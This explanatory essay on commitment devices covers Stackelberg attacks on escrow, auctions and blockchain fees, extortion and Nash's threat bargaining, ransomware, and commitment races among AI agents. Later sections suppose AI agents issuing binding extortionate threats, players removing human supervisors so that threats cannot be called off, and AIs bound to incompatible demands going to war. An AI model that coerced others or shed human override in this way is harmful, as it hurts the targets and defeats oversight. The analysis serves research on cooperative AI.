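Without contracts, A picks B and B plays left. No single contract changes this. But suppose A has the first contract and B the second, and A commits to pick C unless B commits to playing right. If A picked C, C would play right and B would get a payoff of 1, so B commits to playing right and gets 2.

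This threat lowers the payoff of C, a bystander, from 4 to 1. If C can bind itself before A does, it can protect B, the target, by committing to play left if A makes the threat. B would then get 3 by defying A, and A would end up with 2 instead of 3, so A has no reason to make the threat. This defence fails if C can bind itself only after the others, because B has already defied A or given in by then, and playing left would only lower C's payoff by 1.

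Even contracts designed to make trade safe can be open to attack. Landis and Schwartzbach compared two escrow schemes for a buyer and a seller who don't trust each other. In one, both sides put down a deposit, and a program checks the goods if the buyer disputes the delivery. Suppose the goods are worth 7 to the buyer, the price is 5 and the deposit is 1. A seller who can commit first can bind itself to send the wrong goods unless the buyer commits to dispute a correct delivery. A buyer who complies loses its deposit but comes out 1 ahead, whereas with the wrong goods it would only get its money back.

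This is a weak failure, because the seller receives the same 5 whether or not the buyer disputes. The attack relies on the assumption that a player with nothing at stake prefers to hurt the other player. The other scheme uses an outside judge, who sometimes makes mistakes, to settle disputes. A seller that provoked a false dispute would risk losing its payment, and Landis and Schwartzbach proved that this scheme is resilient.

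*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows that an attacker has much more to gain in auctions. Suppose three bidders value an item at $6, $8 and $10, know each other's values, and compete for two identical copies. Normally the two who value it most each bid just over $6. They gain about $2 and $4, the third bidder gains nothing, and the auctioneer collects about $12.

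Now suppose the bidder with the highest value has the first contract. It commits to a tiny bid if the other two commit to even smaller ones, and to its usual bid otherwise. If they agree, it gets a copy for almost nothing, and the other two each have an even chance of getting the remaining copy just as cheaply. Their expected gains rise from 0 and 2 to 3 and 4, so both agree. The auctioneer loses nearly all its revenue. The total gain also falls, from 18 to 17 on average, because the remaining copy sometimes goes to the bidder who values it at 6 rather than the one who values it at 8.

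The leader here only has to say that it will otherwise bid as usual, which is a warning in Schelling's sense, not a threat. The contract lets the bidders conspire against the auctioneer, but it works only if their values are fairly close. For example, if the lowest bidder valued the item at 3, the middle one could buy a copy for about 3 and gain 5, so it would turn the lottery down. Landis and Schwartzbach found that when values are spread evenly over a range, the attack almost always works in large auctions if bidders outnumber items by less than about 53 per cent. The leader can also win over a few reluctant bidders by promising each a free item.

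Most blockchains sell space for transactions through auctions of this kind. On Ethereum, one of the largest, users pay a base fee, which the network destroys, and may add a tip for whoever assembles the next block. The attack also applies there and would eliminate most of the tips.

A contract can also turn a competitive market into a monopoly. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, imagine a buyer walking past a row of vendors who all sell the same item and can produce it at no cost. The item is worth 10 dollars to the buyer at the nearest stall and loses a tenth of its value with each further stall. Without contracts, the nearest vendor can charge only 1 dollar, because the buyer could otherwise get the item free at the next stall.

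When the nearest vendor has the first contract, it can commit to giving its goods away if any other vendor commits to a price below 10. The others then gain nothing by undercutting it, so they may as well commit to charging 10. The buyer can't find a lower price and pays the nearest vendor the full 10. The other vendors and the buyer get nothing whether or not they comply, so this equilibrium depends on them breaking ties in the nearest vendor's favour. The nearest vendor could secure their agreement by giving each of them a small share.

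In this model, the vendors stand for the successive block producers who could process a user's transaction. Landis and Schwartzbach believed the attack was not yet feasible, partly because most blockchains could run only a limited set of instructions.

### Evidence from markets with real money

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, argue that blockchains are a practical way to study how commitment devices fare when programs compete for money. They estimate the sums at stake at between several million and billions of dollars. Most of them worked for blockchain organisations, and the paper draws on earlier research and presents no new data.

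Its main lesson is that whoever operates the device can profit from controlling the order of commitments. A blockchain transaction is a small commitment by its sender that takes effect once a block producer includes it in a block. The block producer can see the waiting transactions, simulate their effects, and place its own just before or after them to take some of the profit. This profit is called maximal extractable value, or MEV, and a theory that treats the device as neutral leaves it out. In the 10-dollar game, an operator that chose which contract came first could sell the first position for up to 8 dollars.

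Sun and colleagues expect AI agents to compete for the position of the "Stackelberg player" in the same way, for instance by stopping rivals' commitments from reaching the mediator. In experiments they cite, learning agents could propose contracts, and one agent ended up taking nearly all the gains from cooperation, as in the ultimatum game.

Sun and colleagues found that real commitment devices are less binding than the theory assumes. Cryptography can prove that a program ran as promised, but in 2023 doing so made even a small language model run 10 to 20 times slower. Most systems therefore relied on watching for violations and penalising them. Like the bonds in the previous section, a penalty fails to deter cheating when the gain exceeds it, which will sometimes happen in markets where a few opportunities are enormous. They mention incidents of this kind with losses of 20 million dollars.

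Much of this probably carries over to AI agents that trade with strangers, since blockchain traders are also programs, can create new identities easily and rarely end up in court. Landis and Schwartzbach, in their work on auctions, suggest that such attacks may help predict how advanced AI systems with internet access will behave. But the profits that Sun and colleagues describe come mainly from controlling the order of transactions, not from contracts that threaten other contracts. The record is therefore good evidence that agents will compete to act first, but much weaker evidence of how often they could then dictate terms, especially where agents have known owners whom others can sue.

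### What the advantage depends on

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, attribute to Schelling the requirements that a commitment be irreversible and that the other side reliably learn of it. Both requirements matter in the 10-dollar game. A responder whose commitment goes unseen has to turn down the low offer it receives, as the previous section noted. If the responder can cancel its contract after hearing the offer, it will do so to accept 1 dollar, and a proposer that knows this will offer 1 dollar.

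The proposer also has to believe that the contract binds, and a greedy ultimatum needs much better verification than a moderate one. Suppose the proposer has seen a contract that requires an offer of 9 but suspects a loophole. It keeps 1 for certain if it offers 9, while an offer of 1 lets it keep 9 if the loophole exists and nothing otherwise. It should give in only if it is more than about 89 per cent sure that the contract will hold. If the contract required 6, which would leave the proposer with 4, about 56 per cent would be enough.

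Finally, an ultimatum works only if the other side is not already bound, which research on attacks often assumes. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024), for example, assumes that the attacker commits first, and leaves open what would happen if every participant could commit. The danger in a commitment race is that both sides bind themselves at the same time to incompatible demands, and neither gets anything.

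### When the other side sees imperfectly

Kyle Bagwell's *Commitment and Observability in Games*, discussed in the previous section, found that a slight chance of error in what the follower observes can eliminate the leader's advantage. In the game between the two firms, suppose the follower's report of the leader's output is wrong 1 per cent of the time. A follower certain that the leader had chosen high output would dismiss a report of "normal" as a mistake, so the leader could switch to normal output and get 10 instead of 7. If neither firm randomises, the only stable outcome is the same as in the game without a leader, where each firm gets 6.

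Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out random choices. With the same payoffs and the same 1 per cent error, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader chooses high output about 99.5 per cent of the time. The follower always chooses low output after a report of "high", and does so about 24 per cent of the time after "normal". The leader's average payoff is 6.98, almost as much as with perfect observation. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that in almost all games of this type, even with many leaders and followers, at least one of the outcomes under perfect observation can still be approximately reached in equilibrium when observation is slightly noisy.

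Players may not find such an equilibrium even if it exists. Schlag and Oechsler's *Loss of Commitment?* compares several models of how players learn or evolve in Bagwell's game. Only one always led to the outcome that favours the leader. In all the others, the leader could lose the advantage, and in typical cases that was the only long-run result.

Leaders kept the advantage in a laboratory experiment. Huck and Müller had students play a similar game for money, with reports of the leader's move that were 100, 99 or 90 per cent accurate. With 99 per cent accuracy, 19 of the 20 leaders were using their advantage by the fifth and last round. With 90 per cent accuracy, half or more of the leaders began by playing as if they had no advantage, but after ten rounds 9 of 11 in a longer session were using it. The followers mostly took the reports at face value, and the leaders learned that they could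 rely on this. When a noisy report showed that the leader had used its advantage, followers replied as if it had not in only 16 of 212 cases.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer best explain when the advantage survives. Bagwell's follower ignores the report because it already knows what the leader will do. If the follower has any real doubt, the report is useful, and the leader can again influence the follower's choice. The same reasoning applies when the follower must pay to observe the leader. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games even a small cost of observing the leader eliminates the advantage among fully rational players, though it returns if players sometimes make mistakes.

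AI agents that meet as strangers will rarely be certain what the other has committed to, so small errors in verification would probably not protect them from ultimatums. A cost of checking for commitments might protect them better. Suppose the proposer in the 10-dollar game thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the responder has bound itself to refuse less than 9 dollars. If the proposer doesn't check, it offers 1 dollar and gets nothing if the responder is bound. If it checks, it can offer 9 dollars in that case and keep 1, so checking is worth only 10 cents to it on average. If the demand were 6 dollars instead, checking would be worth 40 cents. A responder that wants the proposer to check therefore has to demand little enough that the proposer's expected gain from checking exceeds the cost.

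## Extortion and what a binding threat is worth

A responder that has bound itself to refuse less than 9 dollars can at worst leave the proposer with nothing, which is what the proposer would have had if the two had never met. An extortionist threatens to leave its target worse off than if they had never met, and carrying out the threat usually leaves the extortionist worse off too.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple case. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has, but doing so would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. The two have nothing to trade, so Bob would be better off if Alice didn't exist. If nothing binds Alice, he can ignore her, because once he has refused, pressing the button would cost her $500 and gain her nothing. A bond that she forfeits if Bob pays nothing and she fails to press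 would make the threat credible, as long as it is larger than $500. (She would need a larger bond to stop herself from settling for less than $1,000.)

The law must draw a similar line, because threatening to do something legal is sometimes a crime, as in blackmail. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, argues that such a threat is unlawful coercion only if it is contrived, meaning that the person making it would not have carried out the act if they had been unable to threaten it. Alice's threat is contrived, since she would never spend $500 to ruin Bob if she couldn't threaten him first. But this test alone doesn't separate extortion from a hard bargain, because a responder that binds itself to refuse $7 also makes a contrived threat, even though it only withholds a trade.

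### Nash's model of binding threats

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations where threats matter. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, describe his model as a two-stage game. First, each player makes a binding threat, which specifies what it will do if the two reach no agreement. Then each player names the payoff it demands. If the demands are compatible, both players get what they demanded. Otherwise, both carry out their threats.

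The demand stage has many equilibria, because a player that expects the other to ask for a certain share does best to ask for the rest. Nash narrowed them down by assuming that the players are slightly unsure how much there is to divide. Asking for a little more then brings a small gain but risks the whole deal, and the player with more to lose from failure will be more cautious. When the players can transfer money freely, they end up demanding amounts that give both the same gain over what they would get if talks failed.

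Let *s* be the largest total the players can earn together, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be their payoffs if they carry out their threats. A deal adds *s* − *d*₁ − *d*₂ to the total, and the players split this gain equally. Player 1 gets *d*₁ plus half the gain, which equals ½*s* + ½(*d*₁ − *d*₂), and player 2 gets the rest.

The threats affect this result only through the difference *d*₁ − *d*₂. Player 1 chooses its threat to make the difference as large as possible, while player 2 tries to make it as small as possible. This is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. A theorem of the mathematician John von Neumann guarantees that such a game has a value, which player 1 can secure whatever player 2 does and which player 2 can stop it from exceeding. If δ is this value, the final payoffs, as Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) set them out in *Cooperative strategic games*,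 are:

- player 1 gets ½(*s* + δ)
- player 2 gets ½(*s* − δ)

Suppose two players can earn 10 together and split the gain from a deal equally. Without a deal both get 0, but player 1 can threaten to make player 2 lose 5, which would make player 1 lose 1. Player 2 has no threat of its own. If player 1 can't bind itself, player 2 knows it wouldn't lose 1 for nothing, so the threat has no effect and each gets 5. If player 1 can bind itself, failed talks would leave it with −1 and player 2 with −5. A deal would then make each of them 8 better off than if talks failed, so player 1 gets 7 and player 2 gets 3.

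Player 2 still gains 3 compared with never having met player 1, so the bargain as a whole is not extortion as defined earlier. It has the same result as an even trade after which player 1 extorts 2 from player 2. Schelling described how such threats get attached to ordinary business. Two countries may be negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars when one threatens a purely punitive tariff on something else. Schelling called this a "latent extortionate threat", because the target could normally protect itself by refusing to negotiate. Player 2 could refuse all contact with player 1, but it would give up a deal that leaves it 3 ahead even after the extortion. Schelling's remedy was to send negotiators with no authority to discuss goods other than cheese and cars.

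Kohlberg and Neyman use another game to show how far this reasoning departs from ordinary equilibrium analysis (player 1's payoff comes first):

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays top | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Player 1 plays bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 does better by playing top whatever player 2 does, so without commitments player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 5. In Nash's model, player 1 binds itself to play bottom if talks fail, even though it would never want to do so. The difference between the threat payoffs is then 0, so player 2 has to pay player 1 enough that each gets 3.

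Binmore and colleagues caution that the conclusions of Nash's model are meaningful only if the threats are conditional commitments. They note that Schelling's examples show how hard it is to make genuine commitments. Devices that made commitments easy to make and verify would weaken this objection, and Nash's model would then describe more real bargains.

### Harm, cost and credibility

In the example with a joint surplus of 10, each extra unit of harm adds half a unit to player 1's share, and each extra unit of cost takes half a unit away:

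| Harm to player 2 | Cost to player 1 | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 15 | 1 | 12 | −2 |

In the last row, player 2 gives up the whole surplus plus 2 of its own. It would have been better off never meeting player 1, so this bargain is extortion.

Kohlberg and Neyman show why the cost of a threat matters, using the example of two firms that plan to form a cartel and share the profit. Each can threaten to flood the market, but doing so is more expensive for the firm with higher production costs. If the low-cost firm could earn 10 as a monopolist and the other could earn 6, the model gives the low-cost firm 7 and the other 3. An older measure of bargaining power, which ignores what a threat costs the threatener, would give them 5 each.

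A threat is worth less when it is less credible. If both players think player 1 has only a 50% chance of carrying it out, the expected harm falls to 2.5 and the expected cost to 0.5. The difference is then 2, and the split is 6 to 4.

Player 2 may also spend money to reduce the harm. If a backup system would cut its loss from 5 to 2, its share would rise from 3 to 4.5, so it would pay up to 1.5 for the system. That spending is a cost of extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

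Nash's model implies that a threat is worthless if carrying it out would cost the threatener as much as the target. Schelling, by contrast, thought that a driver could successfully threaten to smash an old car with a new one, provided that the other driver believed the threat. The results differ because Nash's players still bargain after choosing their threats, while Schelling's threatener also binds itself to a particular demand. The target then only has to compare the demand with its own loss. In Nash's model, Alice could get $4,750 from Bob, which is half the difference between his loss and her cost. If she could bind herself to a demand before he did anything, she could get nearly $10,000. Agents with good commitment devices could probably bind themselves to demands as easily as to threats, so Nash's figures may understate what the first agent to commit can take.

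### Harming if unpaid and stopping if paid

An extortionist has to convince its target that it will do harm if the target refuses and that it won't if the target pays. Suppose the harm would cost the target 100. If the target thinks the chance of harm is 90 per cent if it refuses and 10 per cent if it pays, paying lowers the chance of harm by 80 percentage points, so the target should pay up to 80. If it thinks the chance is 90 per cent either way, it should pay nothing, however serious the threat.

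Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, studied a threatener that can't bind itself on either point. They found that the threatener gets no money if carrying out the threat would leave it worse off, for the same reason that Bob could ignore Alice. If the threatener would benefit from the harm and the game has a fixed number of periods, it carries out the threat and the victim pays nothing.

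Suppose someone holds an embarrassing photograph that a newspaper would buy for 10, and that publication would cost the victim 100. On the last day, the holder will sell the photograph whether or not the victim has paid, so the victim won't pay. A payment the day before wouldn't prevent the sale either, so the victim won't pay then, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. The holder therefore sells the photograph, although the holder and the victim would both have preferred that the victim pay 50 and the holder destroy it. If there is no known last day, a stream of payments might work, because selling the photograph would end them.

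In this case, a commitment to stop would spare the victim half the loss, but it would also raise the reward for taking such photographs from 10 to 50.

Alice has the opposite problem. She needs a device to make her press the button if Bob refuses to pay, but once he has paid, she has no wish to spend $500 on hurting him. However, she can't easily promise not to threaten him again. If she can bind herself to a new threat as soon as the first payment arrives, Bob may expect to lose everything in instalments and see little point in paying the first. She could gain from giving up the power to make further threats.

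### Ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays for the key. The attacker hardly needs a commitment device to convince the victim that it will keep the files locked, since they are already locked and withholding the key takes no effort. The victim's main doubt is whether paying will bring the files back. An attacker that never expects to deal with the victim again has no reason to restore them once it has the money.

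A believable promise to restore the data helps the attacker because it raises the ransom the victim will pay. Hammond and colleagues give no figures for this effect, but suppose the files are worth 100 and can't be recovered any other way. A victim that sees an even chance of recovery will pay at most 50, and one that sees a 90 per cent chance will pay up to 90. An attack that costs 60 to mount is therefore profitable only if the promise is believable.

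A believable promise can help a victim whose files are already locked, if the attacker charges less than the most the victim would pay. If the attacker charged that maximum of 90, it would keep the entire benefit. The promise would also expose other people to attacks that would not have been worth mounting without it.

Backups reduce what a victim will pay. If the victim could rebuild its files for 40, it would pay at most 36 for a 90 per cent chance of recovering them, so the attack would lose money even if the attacker's promise were believable.

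A ransomware attacker that expects many more victims already has some reason to restore files after payment, because later victims would pay less if they heard that it had broken its promises. A verifiable promise would give a newcomer the same credibility without a track record.

Threats to publish stolen information are harder to settle because the victim can't tell whether the attacker has kept a copy. Hammond and colleagues present verifiable commitments to erase information as a way for AI systems to earn trust. Such a commitment would also remove the victim's doubt, so a blackmailer could charge more for its silence.

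### What automation may change

Hammond and colleagues think AI could make coercion cheaper, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect, particularly if attacks on computer systems improve faster than defenses. They also mention automated blackmail campaigns as one possible misuse of commitment devices.

Cheap messages alone would not make binding threats profitable at scale. Suppose Alice can contact 1,000 people like Bob for $1 each, and one in a hundred pays her $1,000. She collects $10,000 but has to press the button 990 times at $500 each, so she loses $486,000. If automation also cut the cost of each press to $1, she would make about $8,000, and she would break even if only one person in 500 paid. The 990 targets who refused to pay her $1,000 would lose $9.9 million in total. She could avoid the cost of pressing by bluffing, but targets who knew how to check for a binding commitment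 would ignore her.

Automation could also increase the number of agents able to threaten the same target. Kohlberg and Neyman studied a related problem in a model of bribery, where a regulator can approve or block the projects of many firms but must treat them all alike. A single regulator can expect side payments worth about a quarter of the total gains. Two regulators together get about 42 per cent if both must approve, but only about 8.5 per cent if approval from either is enough. An agent that depends on several others, each able to stop its work, is therefore much more exposed to threats than one that can switch between them.

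Threats could also have more complicated conditions. A simple device can check whether money has arrived, but not whether a government has changed its policy or a company has quietly stopped supplying a rival. An AI agent might be able to judge these. Hammond and colleagues suggest that coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more frequent if threats could depend on complicated demands. But complicated conditions leave more room for error. If the agent might mistake compliance for defiance, complying protects the target less, so the target has less reason to do it.

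The most worrying change may be that no one is left who could relent. Schelling suggested handing a threat to an agent whose salary depends on carrying it out and who suffers none of the other consequences. But a human agent can still lose their nerve or take pity. Hammond and colleagues argue that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human can't intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate them to AI.

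The 7 to 3 example shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose player 1 keeps a human supervisor who would call off the harm half the time. The expected split is then 6 to 4, so removing the supervisor could raise player 1's share from 6 to 7. Now suppose that the unsupervised system misfires in one bargain out of ten, wrecking the deal and carrying out the threat. Each misfire lowers each player's payoff by 8. Player 1 still averages 6.2 without the supervisor, so it prefers to remove the supervisor, but player 2's average falls from 4 to 2.2. Player 1 would tolerate a misfire rate of up to one in eight, because player 2 bears half of the damage.

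Hammond and colleagues illustrate the danger with Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", the Soviet system for automatic nuclear retaliation, which would have left little chance for an override once triggered. Keeping a human in charge may not be enough to prevent mistakes. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. This case is evidence about human supervision rather than extortion, because the system was not enforcing a threat.

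### What holds extortion back

To prove that a threat is binding, an extortionist has to let its target inspect something, such as a program, a deposit or a weapon. The target may learn from the inspection who is behind the threat, where to send the police, or how to disable the weapon. If the inspection let player 2 cut the harm from 5 to 2, as the backup system did, player 1's gain from the threat would fall from 2 to 0.5.

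The target also has little reason to help with the inspection. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, another version of Leskelä's essay, concludes that agents may therefore find it much easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion. Refusing to inspect protects a target only if the threatener expects the refusal before committing. The essay makes an exception for simple automatic mechanisms that anyone can understand from the outside. These suit destructive threats well but may be too crude for complicated trade agreements. If only such mechanisms are available, commitment could favour extortion over trade.

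The law refuses to enforce extortionate threats and also punishes people for making them. Shavell (1993), in *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality*, defends criminalising blackmail because it lets people act freely without fear of having to pay to keep lawful but embarrassing information secret.

The fine needed to remove player 1's gain of 2 depends on which act the law punishes. If player 1 expects a fine only when it carries out the harm, the fine adds to what player 1 loses by carrying out the threat. Each unit of expected fine then lowers player 1's share by half a unit, so the expected fine would have to reach 4. A fine for making the threat at all would need an expected value of only 2, because player 1 would owe it even when the threat succeeded. However, the authorities may never hear of a successful threat, since a target that has paid for silence has a reason to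 keep quiet.

Reputation can deter extortion among agents that want to keep trading. If player 1 gains 2 from a threat but drives away another partner it would have earned 5 from, it ends up 3 worse off. Reputation is a weak deterrent against an agent that can return under a new name or that had no honest business to lose.

Targets can also protect themselves by adopting a policy of refusing to give in, or by giving their agents surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something less valuable. Or they can threaten to retaliate. If player 2 could also bind itself to inflict a loss of 5 while losing 1 itself, the two threats would cancel out and each player would again get 5. But if the talks then failed, each would lose 6, whereas without threats each would get nothing.

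## Commitment races and early irrevocable demands

Alice can extort money from Bob only if she commits to a threat before he visibly commits to refusing. Each of them therefore has a reason to commit first, and so do two agents that only want to divide 10 dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, called this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), and argued that it could end in disaster if powerful AI systems took part.

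### Kokotajlo's argument

The argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences, and so don't care whether someone else's past misconduct created the options they now face. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Such an agent gives in to a credible commitment that it has learned about, unless giving in would cost it more by encouraging others to try the same thing.
2. Each agent can therefore gain by binding itself before the other does, because the other will then adapt to it.
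3. An agent that binds itself early knows less about the world and about other agents than it would if it waited.
4. Agents that bind themselves in ignorance of each other may make incompatible commitments, and they then have to carry these out even if the result is terrible for everyone.

In Kokotajlo's words, these agents are "bullies" and "cowards". They would all benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early. He argued that the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on preventing disaster, but he didn't claim that disaster was the likely outcome.

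Kokotajlo argued that even an advanced AI that sees the danger and wants to commit wisely would still be under pressure to commit early. It has to weigh the value of thinking longer against the value of influencing others while they can still adapt to its commitment, so it stops thinking sooner than it otherwise would.

Another reply is that people seldom carry out brutal threats or fight destructive battles today. But an AI might be able to make a lifelong commitment at will by changing its code, which a person can't do. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against than people are, and a system that doesn't expect to meet other powerful agents has little reason to protect its reputation. Kokotajlo added that people do fight, particularly where no authority can stop them.

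### What "first" means

To win a commitment race, an agent needs the other agent to learn of its commitment while that agent can still adapt. Committing earlier is not enough. Suppose A binds itself on Monday to take at least 7 of the 10 dollars. If B hears about this on Monday night, it will settle for 3. If B doesn't hear and binds itself to the same demand on Tuesday, both get nothing, as when the letters in Schelling's example cross in the post.

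An agent might also learn of a commitment before the other agent makes it. If B can predict A's reasoning well enough to see that A will demand 7, B may give way before A has done anything. Kokotajlo thought the race could be especially intense among agents that model each other like this, because they can't bluff and others may be reacting to their thoughts while they are still deciding.

An agent can also bind itself by changing how it makes decisions. An "updateless" agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what it now knows. Kokotajlo compared adopting this rule to making many commitments at once. He once resolved to be updateless himself and was later glad that he could not make the resolution binding.

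### Two agents that punish bullying

Agents can end up in conflict even if they only want to protect themselves. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then bind themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they go to war.

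The Nash solution picks the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose A and B have to share 10 hours of computer time. Each gains 1 from every hour it can use, but B can use only 5 hours. The Nash solution gives each 5 hours, because that split makes the product of their gains largest. A could gain at most 10 and B at most 5, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, which is 6.67 for A and 3.33 for B.

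If A has bound itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and B to Nash's, together they demand 11.67 hours. Each thinks the other is asking for 1.67 hours too many and punishes it. With the standards swapped, A would ask for 5 hours and B for 3.33, leaving some hours unclaimed. The agents therefore clash only if each holds the standard that favours it. An agent may choose that standard on purpose if it knows its position, or by bad luck if it binds itself before it knows.

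### Why both sides claim everything

Economists studied a similar problem much earlier. Miettinen's review, *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (2022), credits Vincent Crawford with the first formal analysis of Schelling's ideas about incompatible commitments. In Crawford's 1982 model, two bargainers announce demands and then learn how much they would each lose by backing down. If prohibitive losses are fairly unlikely, both make aggressive demands, and they fail to agree whenever neither can back down.

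Ellingsen and Miettinen reached a starker result in 2008. In their model, each side can pay a small fee to try to bind itself to a minimum share, and the attempt succeeds with probability *q*. Neither side sees the other's attempt before making its own. If only one attempt succeeds, the other side takes what is left. If both succeed and the demands are incompatible, both sides get nothing.

Suppose two agents are dividing 10 dollars. If neither is bound, they take 5 each, and an unbound agent gives way even when offered nothing. An agent has no reason to bind itself to a demand of 5 or less, because it would do at least as well by staying unbound and saving the fee. Any two demands above 5 add up to more than 10, so lowering a demand from 10 to 6 wouldn't make agreement more likely and would only reduce what the agent gets when it alone is bound. Each agent therefore either demands all 10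 or stays unbound.

With *q* = 0.5, an agent facing a rival that claims 10 can stay unbound and get 5 whenever the rival's attempt fails, which is worth 2.50 on average. If it also claims 10, it gets all 10 in the quarter of cases where only its own attempt succeeds, and 5 in the quarter where both fail. That is worth 3.75. If the rival stays unbound, claiming 10 is worth 7.50 instead of 5. Both agents therefore claim everything, and conflict occurs whenever both attempts succeed, which has probability *q*²:

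| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of conflict | Each agent's average payoff, before the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3.75 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.95 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.10 |

A more reliable device thus makes both agents worse off. Each agent keeps trying to bind itself because it could end up the only one bound if its rival's attempt fails. At 90 per cent reliability, an agent that stayed unbound would average only 0.50, so claiming everything remains worthwhile as long as the fee is below 0.45.

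If attempts never fail, the choice between claiming 10 and staying unbound becomes a game of Chicken with three possible outcomes: A claims everything and B gives way, B claims everything and A gives way, or both randomise. If both randomise and the fee is 5 cents, each claims everything 99 per cent of the time, and they end up in conflict in about 98 per cent of their meetings. *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007) concludes from this version of the model that the only viable alternative to costly conflict is a very unequal relationship in which one side has authority over the other.

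Bade and colleagues' reassuring result doesn't apply here because it requires commitments to be free and certain to hold. Even a small fee makes agents prefer not to commit to a fair share, and a small chance that commitments fail then makes it worthwhile to claim everything.

### Letting the other side see the attempt

As Miettinen recounts, later work found that agreement returns if one side sees the other's attempt to commit before making its own. Suppose A moves first and attempts succeed 90 per cent of the time. If A claimed all 10, B would have almost nothing to lose by claiming 10 too. But if A claims only 9.44, B does just as well by staying unbound, since it would risk losing the remaining 0.56 by attempting its own commitment. B needs to see A's exact demand, but doesn't need to know whether A's attempt has succeeded.

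Visibility removes the conflict but makes being first much more valuable. A now averages about 9 and B about 1, whereas each would average 0.95 if neither could see the other's attempt, so almost all the gain from avoiding conflict goes to A. Miettinen adds that conflict returns if B sees A's demand with some random error, which follows from Bagwell's argument about imperfect observation.

Alternatively, both sides could announce their demands before deciding whether to bind themselves. Li (2011), in *Commitment and compromise in bargaining*, found that compromise then becomes possible, although the two sides may still make incompatible commitments.

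### When agents can back down

Ellingsen and Miettinen assume that a commitment's chance of success doesn't depend on how much the agent demands. Dutta (2011) questioned this assumption in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, where agents make demands before they know what backing down will cost, then learn the costs almost exactly and decide whether to concede. A greedier demand leaves the other side with less to gain by conceding, and so more likely to hold out. If the costs can take any value over a continuous range, this is enough to keep agents from demanding everything.

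Disagreement disappears in this model if both sides face the same uncertain cost, or if they face separate costs and high costs are likely enough. But Dutta found that if backing down is always either free or impossible, conflict with probability *q*² can still occur in equilibrium, whatever the value of *q*.

The type of commitment device therefore matters. An agent that has posted a bond can forfeit it if keeping the commitment would be worse, so a rival has reason to leave it a tolerable deal. The rival has no such reason when the device is sealed hardware that either works or fails, a case closer to the one Ellingsen and Miettinen studied.

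Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2023) extended the analysis to bargaining over many rounds. In each round, both sides announce demands. If the demands are incompatible, either side can accept the other's offer, but it pays a penalty for every dollar it concedes. If neither concedes, they try again in the next round, and the delay makes any eventual deal worth less.

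Claiming everything fails here as well. If A demanded all 10 dollars and B demanded a few cents, A would rather pay a small penalty and concede those cents than wait another round. B, which would have nothing left to live on after conceding, would hold out. For two equally patient agents that know each other well enough to avoid pointless delay, Dutta's formula gives these ranges:

| A's penalty per dollar conceded | B's penalty per dollar conceded | A's share of 10 dollars |
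|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.33 to 6.67 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.74 to 5.26 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.00 to 7.50 |

Raising only A's penalty improves A's share, as Schelling would have expected. Raising both penalties together narrows the range of divisions. If they rise without limit, only one division remains, which depends on how patient the two agents are and on the ratio of their penalties. Agents that don't know each other well may begin with incompatible demands and soften them over time, but the delay can't last forever.

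### When commitments fade

Commitments may also weaken over time. Miettinen describes a model that he and Ellingsen published in 2014, in which a binding demand can lapse at random and the agent can then make a new one. The two sides start with incompatible demands and wait. When one side's commitment lapses, that side accepts the other's terms. Conflict therefore delays agreement but doesn't destroy the whole prize.

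In a simplified version, longer commitments cost both agents more. Suppose both discount future money at 10 per cent a year and a commitment lasts ten years on average. Each can demand at most 6.67 of the 10 dollars, because if it demanded more, the other agent, once free, would rather commit again than accept. The first commitment lapses after five years on average, and this delay reduces the value of what each agent can expect at the outset to 3.33 dollars. If commitments lasted one year on average, each agent would demand 5.24 dollars, the first lapse would come after six months on average, and what each could expect would be worth 4.76 dollars at the outset.

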